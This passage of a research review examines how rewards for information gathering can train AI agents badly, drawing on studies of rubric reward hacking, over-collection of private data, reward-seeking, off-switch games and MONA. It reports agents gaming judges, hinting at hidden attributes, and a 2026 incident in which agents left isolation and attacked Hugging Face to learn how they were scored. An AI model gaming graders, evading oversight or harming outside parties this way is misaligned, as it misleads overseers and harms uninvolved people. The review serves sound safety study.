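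The reward also favours searching over answering from memory. An agent that answers without a tool gets nothing for citations or for the perturbation test, so even a correct answer earns at most one third. A correct answer after one properly cited search can earn two thirds or more. Training may therefore produce agents that use their search results but search when they don't need to.

### Rubrics that reward saying more

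Rubrics offer many ways to look thorough, because many of their criteria reward an answer for containing something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions and compared the judge that supplied the reward with a panel of three stronger judges. At regular intervals, it took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

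With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of what the model was learning to do to earn credit did not meet the criteria. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. A judge of information gathering could make similar mistakes. If a criterion requires the agent to verify a date in an independent source, the judge might accept a second page that copied the first, or a search that returned nothing about the date.

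A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to medical questions from the model trained with the stronger judge and from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

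The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell slightly. The answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics.

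Rubrics for agents could easily have the same imbalance, because it is much easier to list the sources an agent should consult than every search that would be unnecessary. These models answered without tools, though, so the study shows how a model learns to write a fuller answer, not how an agent learns to make more searches.

### Which biases do models find?

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted their own. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a blessing. They trained a small Qwen model on the combined score and tracked the score without the bonus.

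The model exploited the planted bias in six of eight combinations of bias and task. The combined score kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, for example, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The model began to exploit a bias toward certain words after about 100 training steps, but took more than 450 to exploit a bias toward self-praise. It found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. Reinforcing those answers then also made the feature more common, even before the model exploited the bonus directly.

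This is a bad sign for rewards based on visible checking, because checking often accompanies good work and agents would probably find such a bias early. However, the researchers planted only large bonuses, between 0.3 and 1.0, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would exploit a bias as small as 0.04.

They also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of reward hacking. It detected the problem in all six runs and estimated when it began, with a total error of 120 training steps. The agent can help developers decide when to investigate, but it does not correct the reward.

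### Changing the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple fix, which is to remove a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. All attempts at the same question share the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The idea is that a model has less reason to rely on a trick for satisfying one criterion if that criterion is often missing.

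Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% on hard medical questions about 240 steps into training, then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. These are the stronger judge's average scores late in training:

| Questions | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

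Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria missing. Smaller models also benefited in most settings, although the best dropout rate varied. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, because a near-copy of a removed criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. Each condition had only one training run, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

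The benefit is limited because dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers score better on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping each criterion independently with probability f multiplies every answer's expected advantage by 1 − f. It also adds noise to the rewards, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. If nearly every criterion rewards including more, answers that include more will still score better on average when a random half of the criteria are dropped.

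Stopping training earlier would have helped more than dropout. On science questions, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are under the same model when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's rubric score was highest. But the signal can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the stronger training judge, the gap kept shrinking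 until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without rubrics.

### What carries over to new tasks

A judge's errors matter more if the agent repeats them on tasks the judge never scored. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the grader was more likely to accept the answer than reject it.

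The models learned little from a grader's information about particular answers. Even when the rewards came from an answer key or a much stronger judge, the trained models chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained models could by sampling 32 answers to each question and abstaining when too few agreed. The grader's information led to about one more corrected answer per hundred new questions.

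The effect was much larger when a judge rejected correct answers across a whole category. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals that it had known, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still gave the correct capital for 94% of the ones it had refused.

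The judge was only slightly uncertain about the answers it rejected. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers that it rated above 98%. To confirm the cause, they edited the verdicts on the 12 training answers and left the other verdicts unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, refusals rose from 5% when it accepted all 12 to 90% when it rejected them all. Combining judges didn't help, because they were uncertain about the same answers. When trained on a majority vote of five judges, the two models refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals.

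Preferences about form carried over too. A grader that rewarded long answers made the answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

These experiments didn't involve searching, but they suggest what an agent might learn from a judge of its searches. The agent may learn little about the next task from a correct verdict that one search was unnecessary, but it could turn the judge's slight preference for visible verification into a general habit. It could also err the other way and stop checking backups altogether if the judge often marks those checks as wasteful because most of them find nothing wrong. Accuracy on ordinary tasks might not reveal the change. Yue and Vance found that neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the missing capitals, and they recommend examining refusals by category.

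They also tested a way to train without a judge. If at least 20 of 32 answers from the untrained model agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this method scored within 0.2 points (out of 100) of training with the real answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. But in one of six combinations of model and question set, the result was 3.4 points worse because the model was often confident in wrong answers. Developers therefore still need some labelled examples to choose the threshold.

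Agreement among an agent's own answers could help it decide whether it already knows something, but it doesn't measure the value of a search. A database agent that always assumes its backup is valid will agree with itself every time, even when the small chance of corruption justifies a check.

### Does measured information gain avoid the problem?

Early programs that measured information directly, instead of judging whether a search looked useful, could also teach an agent to seek worthless observations. They rewarded curiosity, measured by how badly the agent predicted what it would see next. In theory, the agent would explore a place until it became predictable and then move on.

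An agent can keep earning this reward by watching a television that shows random images, because the images never become predictable. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze and let an agent trained with this reward change the channel. The agent learned to reach the exit much more slowly with the television there.

If the television has eight equally likely channels, each press of the button gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however often the agent has pressed it before. Ten presses would earn the agent 30 bits, but the agent would learn nothing about the backup. The perfect check of the backup in the database example removes only 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and it can do so only once. Measuring EIG about the backup solves this particular problem because the agent then earns zero for pressing the button, but the developer still has to choose the right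 quantity to measure.

*Motif* (2023) used a Llama model to judge which of two messages from NetHack, a complex dungeon game, was more interesting, then trained a reward model on those preferences. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. To discourage repetition, the reward for a message shrank each time the message appeared in a game.

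This did not prevent every form of reward hacking. In a task where the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, some agents trained on both *Motif*'s reward and the task's reward learned to make themselves hallucinate, so that other creatures looked like the Oracle and the program that checked for success accepted them. An information-gathering agent whose reward is based on what it observes can similarly earn more by changing its observations than by finding the truth.

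Rewarding each action by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer is harder to exploit by padding, because the rewards add up to the total change in probability no matter how many actions the agent takes. But this method requires a correct answer during training, which many open-ended tasks lack.

*InfoPO* (2026) uses a signal that doesn't require one. It credits a question when the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next, compared with what it would do without the reply. This discourages the searches Ma and colleagues describe, which are made only to look thorough, because a question earns no credit if the agent ignores the reply.

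A reply can change what the agent does without improving its decision, though. Suppose the database agent asks which of eight teams owns a table, then sends that team a courtesy message. Without the reply, it would have picked that team one time in eight, so the reply makes its next action eight times as likely, a change of 3 bits. If the agent instead asks whether the backup is valid, hears that it is, and migrates, when it would otherwise have migrated one time in eight, the change is also 3 bits. Both questions earn the same reward, although only the answer about the backup improves the decision.

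An agent could also exploit a reward like this by asking vague questions. "Is there anything else I should know?" may bring a long reply, and an agent that responds to every part of it will write something very different from what it would have written otherwise. If the program adds up the change over every word, a longer response can earn more just because it has more words. Averaging over the words removes that advantage but can dilute the credit for one crucial fact in a long message.

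Ask2Decide includes twins, which are facts that look important but never change the best plan. They would be a good test of such rewards. Learning a twin may change what the agent writes in its plan, but a reward that tracked the value of information would be zero for learning it.

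## What are the safety risks and benefits of rewarding agents for gathering information?

Even a reward that tracked the value of information (VoI) exactly could train an agent to do harm. VoI counts only the benefits and harms in the utility function u(a, s), and net value subtracts only the costs the developer has chosen to include. If an observation hurts somebody and neither the utility function nor the costs include that harm, the calculated net value is too high.

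### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose an office agent has to schedule a meeting for Tuesday or Thursday. Maria can attend on only one of those days, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it is Tuesday. The meeting is worth 10 if she attends and 0 if she doesn't, so choosing Tuesday has an expected value of 7. The agent could find out the right day by reading her private messages or by asking her, so each option has a value of information (VoI) of 3. Reading the messages would use computing time worth 0.1, while waiting for her reply would cause a delay that loses 0.5 of value.

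Reading the messages also copies everything else in them into the agent's records. If the records have a 1% chance of leaking, and a leak would do Maria harm worth 500, the expected harm is 5.

| Step | VoI | Cost to the task | Expected harm to Maria | Net value for the task | Net value with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her messages | 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.9 | −2.1 |
| Ask her | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

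An agent rewarded only for the task would read the messages. Asking is the better step once the harm of reading them is counted. The theorem that free information can't hurt an ideal agent doesn't protect Maria, because it applies only to the utility function that the agent maximises. A judge that scored steps for relevance would also wrongly favour reading the messages, since they are relevant and settle the question.

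### What an agent has an incentive to observe

Developers can look for such incentives before they train an agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, the agent's decision and its utility. In one example, a university's model predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. The main chain of causes is

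race → high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy.

Arrows also run from high school and gender to the predicted grade (the decision), and from the predicted grade to accuracy (the utility).

To test whether a fact could have positive VoI, the developer adds an arrow from that fact to the decision. The developer then checks whether someone who already knew the agent's other observations could still learn about the utility from the fact. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test using only the diagram can rule out more facts than this one.

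The quality of education passes the test, so the model would have an incentive to observe it. Gender fails because, in this example, it has no connection with grades. Race also fails, only because the high school is already an input to the model and accounts for everything race could reveal about the grade. Race can still affect the prediction through the high school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive.

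Hiding the high school from the model would remove that influence, but by the same test, race itself could then have a positive VoI. Removing one source of information can therefore create an incentive to find another. A model with fixed inputs can't act on that incentive, but an agent with a search tool could look for the applicant's race.

Adding a source can instead remove an incentive. If the office agent can see Maria's availability in a shared calendar, her messages reveal nothing more about which day suits her, so the agent no longer has an incentive to read them. The diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and the theorem covers only a single decision.

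### Do agents collect more data than they need?

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents retrieve private data that a request doesn't require. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. The agent can use six tools for each request, and human annotators determined the smallest set needed to do what the user literally asked. For example, "Check my balance" requires one lookup, but an agent might also retrieve the user's transactions and card details.

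All seven models made more tool calls than necessary, from 1.18 times the minimum number for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more necessary calls than any other model, so its low figure probably reflects less tool use overall rather than better selection. The wording of the request had the largest effect. Models made almost no unnecessary calls when a request was precise, but they made about 2.7 times the minimum number of calls when it was vague.

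Some of these extra calls may have been helpful. People who reviewed 340 of them considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For vague requests, the unwanted share was 64%.

A simple decision rule could explain the pattern. If an agent thinks a tool is necessary with probability θ, it should call the tool when

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺),

where c⁺ is the cost of an unnecessary call and c⁻ is the cost of missing a necessary one. With costs of 1 and 4, the agent should call any tool that has more than a 20% chance of being necessary. A vague request makes more tools pass this threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues present the rule as an interpretation and don't claim that the models calculate it.

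A judge biased towards visible checks would lower this threshold. If the judge adds a bonus of b for every call, the threshold becomes (c⁺ − b)/(c⁻ + c⁺). With b = 0.5, the agent would call tools that have only a 10% chance of being necessary.

Making agents justify their calls didn't help. On the less precise requests, asking four of the models for a justification raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, so a rubric that gives credit for explaining each lookup could encourage more lookups. Making the models remove unjustified calls before acting lowered the ratio to 1.74. Combining the two steps lowered it to 1.68, though the agents then made 89% of the necessary calls instead of 94%.

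*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined the data agents received as well as the tools they called. Its 1,182 cases include tasks where the agent can request either two laboratory results or a patient's entire record. Every task can be completed without the extra data, and nobody is trying to trick the agent.

Among the ten agents, the share of cases in which the agent received sensitive data it didn't need ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally took more unnecessary data (rank correlation 0.82). But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (both round to 86%) and took unnecessary data in only 21% of cases, so an agent can complete that many tasks without taking as much unnecessary data as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

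The two studies show that models already collect too much information in some situations. Rewarding agents for gathering information could make this worse if the reward doesn't account for the people whose data the agent reads. Neither study trained agents on such a reward.

### Learning about the grader

Training an agent on a grader's score can make information about the grader valuable to the agent. Suppose the agent knows that a user would value version A of a report at 10 and version B at 6, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the grader will accept only A and a 40% chance that it will accept only B. The agent earns 1 point if the grader accepts its report.

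Submitting report A earns 0.6 points on average. Reading the grader's instructions first would raise this to 1, so the instructions have a value of information of 0.4 points for an agent that wants a high score. But reading them would harm the user, because the agent would switch to report B in 40% of cases, lowering the report's average value to the user from 10 to 8.4. An agent that wanted to help the user would submit A regardless, so the instructions would have no value to it.

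An agent trained on a score may want a high score, or it may only have learned to do the kind of work that usually earns one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to distinguish these possibilities. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

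| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, so learning what the grader rewards would have been more useful to it. The researchers supplied those beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would seek that information itself.

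In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks looked for information about how they were scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys.

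The agents' beliefs help explain this. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Answer keys would therefore have been worth little to them, while information about the scorer seemed valuable. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check they were worried about.

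The attack harmed a company that had no part in the evaluation. The incident shows that agents can put great effort into learning how a grader works, even when their task doesn't call for it. It doesn't show which training rewards led to this behaviour, and METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the large number of records.

### Asking before acting

Seeking information can also make agents safer, especially when they ask people what they want. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues instructed models to ask for clarification, the average number of data calls fell from about 1.7 to 1.09 times the minimum. The agents also made only 74% of the necessary calls, but that figure is misleadingly low because the benchmark ended before they could act on the answer.

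An agent that is unsure what people want can have a reason to ask them, even without an instruction to do so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know the utility U of an action it is considering. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

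For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. It estimates an 80% chance that deleting the folder would be worth +10 to the user and a 20% chance that it would be worth −20. Deleting it immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks first and the user always decides correctly, the folder is deleted only when that helps, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than deleting it immediately.

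The general formula for the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action with utility U. If the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this matches the theorem that VoI is never negative. The human's decision is an observation about whether U is above or below zero, and Δ is what that observation is worth.

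The agent's incentive to ask can disappear when people make mistakes. If the user in the example decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so the agent should ask only if e is below one third. If the agent were 98% sure that deletion was safe, acting would be worth 9.4 and asking would be worth 9.8 − 10.2e. It would then act without asking if the user made mistakes more than about 4% of the time.

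Bypassing human oversight can be sensible when the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident agent would bypass people who could have corrected it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

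In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Gathering information elsewhere can also give an agent less reason to ask the user. In the basic game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that with another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If the file agent read the user's messages and became 98% sure that deletion was safe, even a perfect answer from the user would be worth 0.4 instead of 4, because the messages and the answer are substitutes. Rewarding an agent for learning what users want may therefore make it less willing to let them overrule it.

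Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that mistakes in the robot's model of human preferences can remove the incentive. If the file agent's developer left out the possibility that the folder is important, the agent would expect to gain nothing by asking a perfect user and to lose by asking a fallible one. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly.

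Other researchers question whether obedience should depend on this calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a finding by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of a person's preferences can serve that person better than one that always follows orders. It also describes Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown, even if it were certain of its objective.

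Better communication can make an agent defer less. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the robot and the human have different information. Letting them communicate never lowers the best average result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often under their best strategy.

### Too few checks and too many questions

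An agent that gathers too little information can cause irreversible damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to agents that silently delete files or make unauthorised payments, and argues that reviewing finished work doesn't reliably catch such errors. A judge that penalises checks for rare failures could make those failures more common.

Asking about everything isn't a safe alternative. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Asking a user who approves everything gains nothing. In the file example, it has a value of 4 before counting the user's time, the same as deleting the folder immediately, yet the transcript would still show that a person had approved the deletion.

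A question can reduce the value of later ones by tiring the user. Suppose an attentive user allows every good deletion and stops 90% of bad ones, which makes asking before deleting the folder worth 3.6. Before reaching the folder, the agent asks 20 routine questions, each with an apparent net value of 0.05. The tired user then stops only half of bad deletions, so asking about the folder is worth 2. The routine questions added 1 in total but reduced the value of the folder question by 1.6. An agent that valued each question separately would still ask all 20, because the loss appears only later.

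Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could affect training. If developers use a tired user's approvals as labels, a judge may learn to treat the approved actions as safe even when they weren't. Their position paper draws on research about automation and doesn't measure how quickly people tire of agents' questions. Their suggestions include pauses at important decisions and rotating the people who oversee agents.

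### Rewarding steps by foresight

A developer may want to reward useful searches without also rewarding searches that help the agent exploit its grader. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose changing how training gives credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's step earns credit for rewards that come later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives the step only

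r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the step's actual consequences.

An information-seeking action usually lowers the immediate reward and brings its benefit later, so under MONA its reward depends almost entirely on the overseer. For the perfect check in the original database example, the immediate reward rᴵ is −4 and the correct approval rᴬ is 9, for a total of 5. The ideal approval for an observation is therefore its VoI, including any value it has when combined with later steps.

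MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests.

In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to approve the loan. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary and used the hints in its decision, while the model trained with MONA did not. Both methods used the same rewards for individual steps, so the difference came from how they assigned credit.

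Similarly, ordinary training would credit the search for grading instructions with the extra 0.4 points it brings later, while MONA would credit it only if the overseer considers it useful. This removes one incentive to study the grader, although an agent might still do so for other reasons.

MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. If the overseer considers only the scheduling task, it will still approve of reading Maria's messages. The agent also has an incentive to make a step seem more useful to the overseer than it is, so it can learn to exploit the same judge biases that agents exploit in other training.

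MONA also limits what an agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that experts first thought was a mistake. An overseer who didn't understand such a move wouldn't reward it. An overseer who valued the perfect check at 3 instead of 9 would give it a total of −1, and the agent would learn to skip it. Ordinary training could correct this by showing that agents that check do better, but MONA deliberately excludes that evidence.

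One solution is to base the overseer's estimates of what a search is worth on real outcomes, but this can bring reward hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a separate, unchanging model make the decision. The agent again learned to hint at the applicant's nationality, because the other model responded to the hints. Records from earlier agents might be safer, since the agent in training can't influence them. But if some of those agents had exploited their grader, an overseer trained on their rewards could learn to approve of the same tricks.

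*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in a simple grid game. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With perfect approval, MONA agents behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never cheated. With the best learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it usually failed the task, behaving as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The poor performance may reflect too little training, and a longer run might also have given the agent time to learn to cheat.
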